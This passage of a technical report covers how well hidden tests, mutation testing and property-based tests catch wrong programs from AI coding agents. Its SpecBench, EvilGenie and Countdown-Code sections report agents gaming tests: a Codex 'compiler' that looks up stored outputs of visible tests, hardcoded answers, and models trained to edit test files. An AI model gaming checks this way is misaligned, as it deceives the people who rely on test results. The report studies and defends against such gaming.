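Real attempts aren't independent, because solvers use whatever they learn from a rejection. *EvilGenie*'s test script, for instance, prints the input and the expected output of a failed visible test. If hidden tests printed the same details, the solver could hard-code one answer after each rejection and pass all of a set of ten hidden tests after at most ten rejections. A plain "fail" reveals less, but it still lets the solver discard one approach and try another.

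An earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues illustrates how far a score can drift when agents keep working on it. The agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. A public measurement timed the code alone, and a private one timed it as part of training a whole model. The rate of public improvements was 26.4 percentage points higher than the rate of private ones after 10 steps, and the gap grew to 57.8 points after 100 steps. If the results of a hidden test set steer the search, it plays the same role as the public measurement.

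Developers can avoid this by reserving a hidden set for a single final decision and not using its results to choose between candidates or guide repairs. If a rejected solver gets another chance, developers can add the old hidden tests to the visible ones, but they need new hidden tests for the next decision.

Publishing hidden tests can make them ineffective even if the solver never retries. Many benchmarks take their tasks from public code, where the tests and the fix are online, and a solver with network access may find them. Jain, at the AI code editor company Cursor, found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that scores fall when evaluators restrict this access. Dan and colleagues now cut off all network access except the connection to the model.

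### SpecBench

The 30 tasks in *SpecBench* range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. On average, a task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues subtract the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

Almost all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had an average gap of 43 to 48 points between the two scores, depending on the method used to choose which candidate to develop further. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but the gaps did not disappear. Newer models have replaced the ones in this experiment, so the averages may be out of date.

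The gap tends to grow with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The line rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the paper's abstract gives 28).

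The fit is weak, with an R² of 0.21 where 1 is perfect, so the number of lines is a poor guide to any particular task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that what matters is how many parts have to work together, which code size measures only roughly.

The most extreme case came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the C compiler task. The agent ran the visible test programs through a real compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it used only the visible score.

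On the SQL task, one program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones without cheating. Its code for joining, grouping and filtering was in separate parts that didn't share information about columns. A query that joined two tables and then grouped by a column from the second table failed because the grouping code couldn't find that column. The 35% is a rough figure because the task has only 11 hidden tests, but the fault is clear.

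If combined features cause the failures, showing the solver some combined tests should help. Zhao and colleagues tried this without changing the hidden tests. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. They argue that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but had no reason to, but don't make a harder task easier. The gap alone isn't enough to confirm this, because it also shrinks when the visible score falls.

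For most of the agents and search methods, the worst gaps persisted or grew as the agents took more steps.

### A random holdout on short problems

*EvilGenie* tested the simplest kind of hidden set on 154 hard programming-contest problems. For nine of them, the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. The program counts below are calculated from the published percentages for three coding agents on the other 145. "Known wrong" includes programs that were too slow.

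| Agent | Passed the visible tests | Known wrong | Also passed the hidden tests | Known wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 70 | 9 (12.9%) | 64 | 3 (4.7%) |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 114 | 2 (1.8%) | 112 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 92 | 1 (1.1%) | 91 | 0 |
| All three | 276 | 12 (4.3%) | 267 | 3 (1.1%) |

The hidden tests removed nine of the twelve known wrong passes. The remaining shares are lower bounds, because the researchers read only the programs that one of their detection methods flagged and a small sample of the others. All three models date from 2025.

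Claude Code wrote the three wrong programs that passed every test. All three were heuristics, shortcuts that work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. *EvilGenie* describes heuristics that search small inputs properly and return a fixed answer for large ones. If that answer is right for most large inputs in the test suite, a random part of the same suite won't expose the shortcut. A larger random part wouldn't help much, because the fault lies in the original choice of test cases.

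*EvilGenie* nevertheless concludes that hidden tests added very little compared with a language model that reads each program and looks for cheating, which missed no known case on these 145 problems. But this conclusion is about detecting gaming, not deciding which programs to accept. Four of the nine programs that the hidden tests removed were honest attempts, which a judge looking only for cheating would correctly not have flagged. Three of them were too slow and one missed an edge case.

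On the same 145 problems, the hidden tests caught every wrong program that had hardcoded answers or tampered with the tests. *EvilGenie* therefore suggests using hidden tests as a cheap first filter before a more expensive review by a model.

### Failing a hidden test doesn't prove gaming

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, object to treating every hidden-test failure as gaming, because a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones through an ordinary mistake. They needed to distinguish the two in their own experiment. They had trained small models on number puzzles in which a model could also cheat by editing the test file, and wanted to know whether the models would then cheat on ordinary Python exercises.

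The models received up to three tests per exercise, and the rest stayed hidden. A second model read each program and both sets of tests. It flagged a program as gaming only if the program copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that could not work in general. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Among one model's programs that passed the visible tests, the share flagged as gaming rose from 4% to 41% during training.

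The objection is sound, and it applies to the name "reward hacking gap". When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs in *SpecBench* by type of failure, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases, and they don't regard the SQL program as deliberate cheating. The gap is better understood as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason.

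The objection makes little difference to someone deciding whether to accept a program, because a program that fails a fair hidden test is wrong either way. It matters more for comparing how often models cheat.

The test itself may also be at fault, in which case the program is neither gamed nor wrong.

### Hidden tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in this widely used benchmark. OpenAI chose the tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers independently reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because the audit covered only the hardest tasks, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

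In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to add type information to the diagrams that a tool draws of Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. A program that met every requirement in the description but used another name for the function failed before any test could run.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description never mentioned. For example, one fix to a mathematics library had dealt with three separate bugs. The tests covered all three, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

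Careful screening had not prevented this. Three experts had reviewed each candidate task in 2024 to remove unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Zeng and colleagues note that the annotators in that review flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

Unfair hidden tests also favour a solver that remembers the original fix. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the project's release history.

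In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come with longer, human-written requirements. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

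Some of these flaws cause false acceptances rather than false rejections. The engineers judged that for 9.4% of the benchmark, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents reported this for only 4.1%. A benchmark can therefore reject correct programs on some tasks and accept wrong ones on others, and its overall score won't reveal either problem.

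The tests in both benchmarks came from the developers who made the original fixes, who wrote them to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion that the solver never sees. Other tests can have the same problem. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks. The defects found included requirements that appear only in the tests and tests that reject valid behaviour. The maintainers released the repairs they accepted as a new version of Terminal-Bench.

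### What repair costs

The repair of SWE-bench Pro gives an idea of how much work fair hidden tests require. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They counted each task once, under its main defect:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
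| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The instruction gives away details of the tests or the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are two thirds of the benchmark, but the share with unfair tests is smaller. The largest group mostly needed changes to the files that run the tests, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. Unstated requirements were the main defect in 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark.

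The paper's abstract says 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the whole repair. According to the detailed account, they spent those hours on one part of it, ruling on problems that automated audits had reported in 200 tasks, which comes to about two hours per reported task. Dividing 404 hours by all 480 tasks would give about 50 minutes each, but would probably understate the time required, since there were other rounds of editing before and after.

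The engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference implements it. They didn't change the tests to fit the instruction. If a test depended on incidental details of the original fix's code, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

A second engineer checked each repaired instruction by writing a program from it, without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The repair went into the benchmark only if that program passed the hidden tests. This directly tests whether the instruction contains enough information, though one passing program doesn't prove that every correct program would pass.

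Adding a few words to the instruction was often enough to fix a task. One task asked for a tool that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the tool couldn't read an application's name, agents followed the instruction and used the name of its folder, "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No agent had passed this task before, but all five systems in the comparison passed once the instruction mentioned removing ".app".

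Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks remaining in the repaired benchmark, so the tests can be wrongly rejecting its solutions on only a few tasks. Dan and colleagues note that the original fixes are older than the models, so the model may have solved some tasks by recalling those fixes.

The repair did much less to stop incorrect programs from passing. The engineers added only one line of test code and discarded tasks whose tests they found too weak. In one discarded task, a program was supposed to store and retrieve data in a cache, but it could pass with a storage function that did nothing and a retrieval function that never found anything. A blind rewrite of the task doesn't uncover this kind of weakness, because it shows only that a correct program can pass.

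## Measuring a test suite by mutation testing

Mutation testing looks for gaps in a test suite by deliberately breaking the reference solution and rerunning the tests. Each broken copy, called a mutant, normally contains one small fault. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the developer has found a fault that the suite doesn't catch.

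The method needs only a reference solution and the tests, so a developer can use it before solvers have submitted any wrong solutions to try the tests on.

### Five mutants of the interval task

A mutation tool makes its edits by following rules called mutation operators. Each operator covers one kind of edit, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, swapping `max` for `min`, changing a constant or deleting a function call. The tool applies every operator wherever it fits, and each edit produces a separate mutant. It then runs the suite on all the mutants and lists the survivors. For each survivor, a developer writes a test that the reference must pass and the mutant must fail.

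Here are five mutants of the reference solution to the interval task, with the results of the three visible tests:

| Change to the reference | Result | Test that kills the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| `sorted(intervals)` becomes `intervals` | killed | [5,7], [1,2] |
| `max` becomes `min` | killed | [1,10], [2,3], among others |
| `max(merged[-1][1], end)` becomes `end` | killed | [1,10], [2,3] |
| `<=` becomes `<` | survives | to be written: [1,3], [3,5] |
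| `merged[-1][1]` becomes `merged[0][1]` in the comparison | survives | to be written: [1,2], [4,6], [5,8] |

The fourth mutant is the strict comparison from the beginning of the report, and it survives until a test includes intervals with touching endpoints. The fifth compares each new interval with the first merged interval instead of the latest one. It fails only when two intervals overlap after a gap, and no visible test covers that case. The new test expects [1,2], [4,8], but the mutant returns all three intervals unchanged.

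The table also shows which tests the suite needs. Only the test with nested intervals [1,10], [2,3] kills the third mutant, so if a developer deleted it as redundant, the suite would no longer catch this fault.

### The score, and mutants that no test can kill

Some edits change the code but not what it does. Suppose the author of the reference had written the update without `max`:

```python
if end > merged[-1][1]:
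    merged[-1][1] = end
```

Changing `>` to `>=` changes the comparison's result only when the two endpoints are equal. The mutant then replaces a number with the same number, so no input can reveal the change. Such a mutant is called equivalent. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a real Python project, where the edit turned `len(unknown) == 0` into `len(unknown) <= 0`. The length of a list is never negative, so the two conditions always give the same result.

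The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills. If a tool makes 40 mutants, of which 4 are equivalent, and the suite kills 27, the score is

27 / (40 − 4) = 75%

If nobody had identified the four equivalent mutants, the score would be 27/40, or 67.5%, and no additional tests could have raised it above 90%.

No program can decide in every case whether a mutant is equivalent. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) remove duplicates and mutants that don't compile, but therefore leave the equivalent ones in, on the grounds that they are rare. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) cite estimates from earlier studies that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent, while the figure reported for one recent system is 3.45%.

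The score also depends on the mutation operators. If a tool adds a hundred mutants that crash on every input, almost any suite will score higher without having improved. A score is therefore best used to compare two suites on the same mutants, and the list of surviving mutants is often more useful than the score.

### Why running every line isn't enough

Developers more often measure a suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. In the interval task, the first visible test alone gives 100% line coverage of the reference solution and takes both branches of the condition, but it kills only one of the five mutants in the table.

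Line coverage records whether a test ran a line, not whether the test checked the result. If a developer deleted the expected output from every test in a suite with 100% coverage, the coverage would not change, but the tests could detect only crashes and endless loops.

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of this, in which the tests that language models wrote for one short Java exercise covered every line and branch but killed only 4% of the mutants.

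Another of their examples, a function that checks whether a date is valid, involves the same kind of boundary as the interval task. The function rejects any day in April below 1 or above 30. The models usually tested the invalid day 0 and valid days from 2 upwards, but they often left out 1 April, so a mutant that rejected the first of the month survived.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then included the mutants in the prompt, along with the location and type of each edit and whether the existing tests had killed it. With this feedback, a model's tests killed 89.5% of 1,144 mutants on one set of exercises and 89.1% of 1,900 on another. These results show that a model can write tests to kill mutants it has been shown, but not that those tests would catch mistakes nobody planted.

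### From planted faults to real ones

Two assumptions from a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward connect planted faults with real ones. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so their mistakes resemble small edits. The coupling effect is the claim that tests that catch all simple faults will also catch most complex ones, because a complex fault usually changes some behaviour that a simple fault would also change.

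A good test of these assumptions uses mutants to improve a suite and then counts how many real bugs the suite finds. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test vs Mutant* with a system called AdverTest. One language model writes tests for a Java method, and a second writes mutants of the method, each with a single changed line. The first model then writes new tests to catch the mutants its tests missed, and the second writes new mutants where the tests still look weak. They alternate for a few rounds, always ending with the test writer.

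Chang and colleagues used bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects, each paired with its fixed version. Both models saw only the fixed version. The tests then ran on the buggy version, and a bug counted as found if at least one test failed there but passed on the fixed version. Someone with an acceptance check is in much the same position, because they have a trusted program first and receive the wrong one later.

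One of the bugs was in JFreeChart, a charting library. A method that arranges blocks inside a container of fixed size crashed when the left block was wider than the container. The initial tests missed this, as did the tests from four other tools. Two of the 70 mutants that the second model wrote recreated the fault, for instance by replacing `Math.max` with `Math.min`. Both survived, and the test that the first model wrote to catch them also exposed the real bug.

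To find out which part of the system mattered, Chang and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time. They used 50 bugs and the open model GPT-OSS-120B:

| What the test writer receives | Real bugs found | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Details of surviving model-written mutants | 54% | 88.2% |
| Details of surviving rule-based mutants | 46% | 85.7% |
| Only the information that some mutants survive | 40% | 77.5% |
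| The lines that no test has run | 34% | 80.3% |
| Nothing (a single round of tests) | 26% | 68.6% |

The test writer found more real bugs with feedback about mutants than with feedback about coverage, even when it knew only that some mutants had survived. In that version, its tests ran fewer lines than in the coverage version but found three more bugs. With only 50 bugs, gaps of three or four could be due to chance, but the gap of ten between detailed mutant feedback and coverage feedback is more convincing.

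An experiment of this kind, which changes only the feedback the system receives, is stronger evidence than a correlation between mutation scores and bugs found. A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and find more bugs, so the two numbers would rise together even if mutants were a poor guide. Suite size could still affect the experiment's result, since the versions may have ended up with different numbers of tests.

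Results from the full set of 200 Defects4J bugs are also evidence against coverage as a measure. EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests with high coverage, ran about 69% of the lines and found 44% of the bugs. AdverTest, which used DeepSeek V3.2 and wrote its tests specifically to kill mutants, ran about 62% of the lines and found 67% of the bugs, though it still missed a third of these real faults.

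Wang, Deng and colleagues checked whether the tests that reveal a bug also kill mutants of the corrected code, using 1,991 real Java bugs. The tests did so for 92.6% of the bugs when the mutants came from the team's own system, which trains a model on mutants that resemble known bugs and shows it similar past fixes. With mutants from two earlier ways of prompting a model, the figures were 57.9% and 32.0%.

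The 92.6% figure does not show that the mutants closely resemble real bugs. If a mutant crashes on every input, any test kills it, including the test that reveals the real bug. The study therefore also measured how similar the two sets of failing tests are. This similarity is the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the bug, divided by the square root of the number that fail on the mutant times the number that fail on the bug. If one test reveals the bug, and that test and three others kill the mutant, the similarity is 1/√(1 × 4), or 50%. The system's average was 38%, so a typical mutant resembles the real bug only loosely.

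### What a perfect score leaves open

With the two new tests, the interval suite has five tests and kills every mutant in the table. At least two wrong programs from earlier in the report can still pass it.

The memorised table can still pass the suite if it gains two entries for the new tests. It isn't a small edit of the reference, and its author wasn't trying to write a correct program, so the competent programmer hypothesis doesn't apply to it. The mutation score doesn't account for whether the solver can read the tests, which determines whether the table passes.

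The other is an honest mistake, the program that compares each interval with the one just before it. None of the five tests has an input that exposes it, such as [1,10], [2,3], [5,6]. The coupling effect fails here, because tests that catch five simple faults miss a slightly more complex one. More operators would produce more mutants, which might lead to a test that catches the mistake, but this isn't guaranteed.

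A test suite that catches 95% of mutants will catch 95% of a solver's wrong programs only if those programs resemble the mutants. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the suite accepts every correct program. If 5% of the wrong programs pass, 3.2% of all passing programs are wrong. But if half of the wrong programs are memorised tables that always pass, and 5% of the other half pass, that share is 25.9%, and the mutation score is still 95%.

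Even for mutants of a single kind, a perfect result leaves some doubt. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, give the bound. If a fixed suite kills all of M mutants drawn at random, then with 95% confidence the chance that another mutant of the same kind survives is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/M)

For 32 mutants the bound is 8.9%, and for 64 it is 4.6%. The bound doesn't cover other kinds of faults.

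A test suite can also get a high mutation score while rejecting correct programs, because the score does not penalize this. If one mutant of the interval task returns tuples, a test that requires lists kills it and raises the score, even though the test also rejects correct programs that return tuples. A developer who wants to kill every mutant has to check whether the task forbids what each surviving mutant does.

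### Mutants written to pass the existing tests

Most rule-based mutants are too easy to kill. Kiele and colleagues ran mutmut, a common mutation tool for Python, on the 164 exercises in HumanEval. It made 2,841 mutants, but 2,536 either didn't run properly or failed the exercises' original tests. Only the remaining 305 passed those tests and so could have revealed gaps in them.

Kiele and colleagues therefore gave a language model the task description, the reference solution and the existing tests, and asked for one mutant that passes the tests but is wrong on other valid inputs. They call such mutants test-aware. They told the model to look for inputs the tests don't cover, plan a minimal change, and reason through each test without running it before answering. For comparison, the same model wrote mutants without seeing the tests.

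To judge the results automatically, they used the much larger EvalPlus test suites. A mutant counts as a verified fault if it passes the original tests and fails at least one of the larger set. These are the shares of mutants that qualified, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model:

| Method | HumanEval (164 tasks) | MBPP (378 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Model doesn't see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
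| Rule-based tool (mutmut) | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The model produced 144 verified faults and mutmut, the rule-based tool, produced 126. These totals are much closer than the percentages because mutmut made about 17 mutants per HumanEval exercise, while the model made one. However, a person has to read more mutmut mutants to find a similar number of faults. Of the 305 mutmut mutants that survived the original tests, 41% were verified faults, compared with 94% of the model's 153 survivors.

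The result depends on the model. GPT-4.1 Mini, which is older and smaller, reached only 31.7% on HumanEval. Retries help a great deal. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had up to three attempts and was shown why each had failed, it produced a verified fault for 98.2% of the HumanEval exercises. With the same feedback but without the tests in its prompt, it still reached 83.5%, because each failed attempt revealed something about the tests.

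Some of the model's mutants passed even the larger suites. One of the researchers read all 65 that came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 9 were equivalent to the reference, 7 depended on something the task left unclear, and 49 were real faults. One exercise asks how often one string occurs in another, but none of its tests searches for an empty string.

"Verified" means only that the mutant differs from the reference on a tested input. In Zhang's review, about half of the programs that failed the larger MBPP suite were not wrong. A solver wrote those programs to complete the exercise, while a model wrote these mutants to introduce a bug, so the share of harmless differences is probably lower here, though it is unlikely to be zero.

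Test-aware mutants resemble the wrong patches that Rajan's attacker wrote, except that the prompt forbids the model to rewrite the function or add arbitrary constants. This restriction keeps the mutants realistic as honest errors, but it also excludes the memorised table. Someone worried about gaming would have to drop the restriction and ask for any program that passes, which would turn the exercise into an attack on the check.

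Meta's ACH system uses language models to write both mutants and the tests that kill them. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe its use on privacy-critical code in apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and note that equivalent mutants are one of its difficulties. Concentrating the mutants on one type of harm shows developers whether the suite would detect the faults they fear most, rather than how good it is in general.

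AdverTest's mutants also depend on the existing tests, since the second model writes new mutants around the survivors and on lines that no test has run. When Chang and colleagues adapted the system to Python, they found that many lines had tests but no mutants. The system found 7 of 12 recent bugs, and 11 after they had the model write mutants for those lines too. The sample is tiny, but the step takes little extra work, and surviving mutants can't show that the tests are weak on a line the tool never changed.

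### Rewarding a model for the mutants its tests kill

A coding agent often writes its own tests and uses them to decide which of its patches to submit, but these tests are frequently too weak to reject any patch. Mohsin and colleagues examined the tests that an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote for its patches to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The typical test contained no assertions, which are the statements that compare a result with the expected one.

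They trained the model on 230 of the benchmark's tasks to write better patches and better tests together. For each attempt, the training program makes eight altered versions of the model's patch, some with fixed operators and some with Claude Opus 4.8. It keeps the versions that fail the benchmark's tests, along with other incorrect patches the model has written for the same task. It then runs the model's test on all of these incorrect patches.

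Most of the reward depends on whether the patch is correct. The rest depends largely on the share of mutants (wrong programs) that the test rejects, with a bonus for rejecting them all. The model is penalized if the test rejects its patch when the patch is correct, and penalized twice as much if the test accepts its patch when the patch is wrong. A test can't earn credit by crashing, because a mutant counts as killed only when an assertion fails.

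Mohsin and colleagues then tested the model on the benchmark's other 270 tasks. They report the share of correct patches among those the model's tests accepted, which is one minus the wrong-pass share. The right-hand column below is calculated from that figure.

| Training | Tasks solved at the first attempt | Wrong-pass share of the model's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 35.2% | 73.2% |
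| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 71.5% |
| Full reward, without mutants | 38.1% | 70.5% |
| Full reward, with crashes counted as kills | 39.6% | 67.0% |
| Full reward, with rule-based mutants only | 40.4% | 65.0% |
| Full reward | 43.0% | 58.3% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that mutants can lower a wrong-pass share. In the rows without mutants, the other parts of the reward achieve little. Even the best version accepted more wrong patches than correct ones, partly because the published error rates imply that only about one patch in ten was correct to begin with.

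The error rates give a fairer picture. Before the training, the model's tests accepted 72% of correct patches and 27% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplied the odds of correctness by about 2.7. After the training, they accepted 80% of correct patches and 12.6% of wrong ones, which raised the factor to 6.3. Patches counted as correct if they passed the benchmark's tests, but Rajan showed that these tests accept some wrong patches, so the true figures are probably a little worse.

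How well a trained test works depends strongly on where the wrong programs come from. Mohsin and colleagues measured four sources separately. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds.

| Source of the wrong programs | Wrong programs rejected | Correct alternatives accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators used in training | 91% | 80% | 8.9 |
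| Other operators | 84% | 78% | 4.9 |
| Mutants from another language model | 79% | 76% | 3.6 |
| Real wrong patches from other solvers | 74% | 78% | 3.0 |

Based on the mutants used in training, one would expect these tests to pass 9% of wrong patches, but they passed 26% of real wrong patches. If 60% of all patches were correct, 18% of those that passed would be wrong, rather than the expected 7%.

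Easy mutants make this problem worse. When Mohsin and colleagues trained with rule-based mutants alone, the model learned to write tests that killed every mutant in training but only 66% of a fresh set. With the stronger model as a source of mutants, the tests killed every mutant on only 88% of the training tasks, but they killed 85% of the fresh mutants. A suite may reach a perfect score quickly because the mutants were too easy.

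The trained tests also rejected more than a fifth of correct alternative patches. This was partly because the reward credited each assertion for every mutant it killed but didn't penalize it for rejecting a correct patch. A variant with this penalty raised acceptance of correct alternatives from 78% to 84%, and its tests also rejected slightly more wrong patches.

### Machine time and human time

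In its simplest form, a mutation run repeats the whole test suite once for every mutant. With 400 mutants and a 30-second suite, this takes 12,000 seconds, or 3.3 hours. The tool can reduce the time without affecting the result by stopping at the first failing test for each mutant, skipping tests that never run the changed line, and spreading the mutants over several machines.

Running only a random sample of the mutants saves more time. A sample of 100 of the 400 takes 50 minutes, and if the suite scores 75% on it, the score for all 400 is probably within about 7 points of that. This is good enough for judging the suite but less useful for repairing it, because the other 300 mutants never run and any that the tests would miss are not identified.

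For a change to an existing code base, the tool can restrict mutation to the changed lines. Mohsin and colleagues made eight mutants of a patch that changed 11 lines. At 30 seconds each, eight mutants take four minutes. Very large companies mostly have to restrict the scope. Kiele and colleagues cite a report that calculating a mutation score for Google's two billion lines of code is generally infeasible. They also cite a study of mutation testing in industry, which recommends showing developers the few mutants that point to a useful test instead of pursuing a complete score.

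Model-written mutants cost more each but take less time per useful result. With GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, Kiele and colleagues needed 36.6 seconds per verified fault on HumanEval, compared with 54.0 seconds for mutmut, which has no model fees. AdverTest, which also writes the tests, took about eight minutes and $0.27 per Java method with DeepSeek V3.2.

Judging the survivors can take longer than running the tests. If the 400 mutants had the same proportions as the 40 in the earlier example, 130 would survive, and 40 of those would be equivalent. At an assumed five minutes each, a developer would need almost 11 hours to read all 130, and would spend nearly a third of that time on mutants that no test can kill.

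Language models could in principle do this sorting, but an early attempt went badly. Straubinger and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, write tests for 7,380 mutants from ten Python projects. The model could also declare a mutant equivalent, and under at least one version of the prompt it did so for 2,427 of them. Tests aimed at those mutants killed 1,086, and tests the model had written for other mutants killed another 599, leaving 742 that none of these tests killed.

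The researchers then examined 122 of the remaining mutants by hand and killed 98 with simple tests. From this they estimate that only about 146 of the 2,427 mutants, or 6%, were really equivalent. A developer who had trusted the model's classifications would have dismissed more than 2,000 real faults as harmless. Newer models may do better. The experiment also suggests an easy first step, running every available test on every mutant before anyone reads the survivors. Here, that eliminated 45% of the mutants that were still alive.

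## Testing general properties on generated inputs

The five tests that kill every mutant of the interval task still accept the faulty program that compares each interval with the one just before it, because none of them uses an input that exposes the fault. In a property-based test, a developer states a rule that must hold for every valid input, such as "no two intervals in the result share a point", and the computer generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and checks the rule on each. The faulty program breaks this rule on 13.3% of random lists of three intervals with widely spread endpoints, so a hundred such lists will almost certainly expose it.

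### The parts of a property-based test

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the idea as a formula. If f is the program, pre(x) means that the input x is valid, and P is the property, the test looks for exceptions to

for all x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

A property-based test can't try every possible input, so it tests a sample. A generator draws valid inputs, and a runner calls the program on each one and checks the property. When the property fails, the runner shrinks the input, meaning it looks for a smaller one that still fails.

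Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. The usual tool in Python is Hypothesis, which supplies the runner, the shrinking and the building blocks for generators. It tries 100 inputs by default. The developer has to supply the property and combine the building blocks into a generator. For the interval task, the whole test fits in a few lines:

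```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

endpoint = st.integers(0, 10)
interval = st.tuples(endpoint, endpoint).map(sorted)

def covered(intervals):
    return {n for start, end in intervals
              for n in range(start, end + 1)}

@given(st.lists(interval))
def test_merge(intervals):
    result = merge(intervals)
    starts = [start for start, end in result]
    assert starts == sorted(starts)                # sorted
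    for left, right in zip(result, result[1:]):
        assert left[1] < right[0]                  # disjoint
    assert covered(result) == covered(intervals)   # same integers
    assert merge(result) == result                 # stable
```

The generator draws two numbers from 0 to 10 and sorts them, so no interval ends before it starts. The four assertions check that the merged intervals are in order, share no points, cover the same integers as the input, and don't change when merged again.

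Suppose the runner tries this on the program with the strict comparison, and the first failing input is [4,9], [2,4], [0,1], [6,8]. The runner deletes [0,1] and then [6,8], and the test still fails each time. Deleting either of the other two makes the test pass, so both stay. The runner then lowers the numbers as far as it can and ends with [0,0], [0,0], two copies of a single point that the program should have merged into one.

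Small failing inputs are easier for people to read, and they also help models repair code. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on repairing faulty programs and varied which failing input they were given. On easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, the shortest input raised the share of problems solved by 13.2 percentage points and the longest by 9.1. On hard problems, the gains were 4.0 and 2.2 points.

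### Which property catches which fault

Each of the four properties misses some wrong programs. The table adds two programs to the ones from earlier sections. One always returns an empty list, and the other merges even neighbours such as [1,2] and [3,4], which share no point.

| Program | Sorted | Disjoint | Same integers | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict comparison | passes | fails | passes | passes |
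| Comparison with previous interval | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Memorised table | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Always an empty list | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Also merges neighbours | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Only the disjointness property catches the strict comparison, and only because the developer wrote `<` in the assertion. A developer who believes that touching intervals may stay separate would write `<=`, and the faulty program would pass. The empty list passes three of the four properties because it is sorted, has no overlaps and stays the same when merged.

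The last program passes everything. The intervals [1,2] and [3,4] cover the same integers as [1,4], so the check on integers doesn't detect the difference. Changing the range to `range(2 * start, 2 * end + 1)` fixes this by also checking the points halfway between integers. The program then fails because 2.5 is in [1,4] but not in the input.

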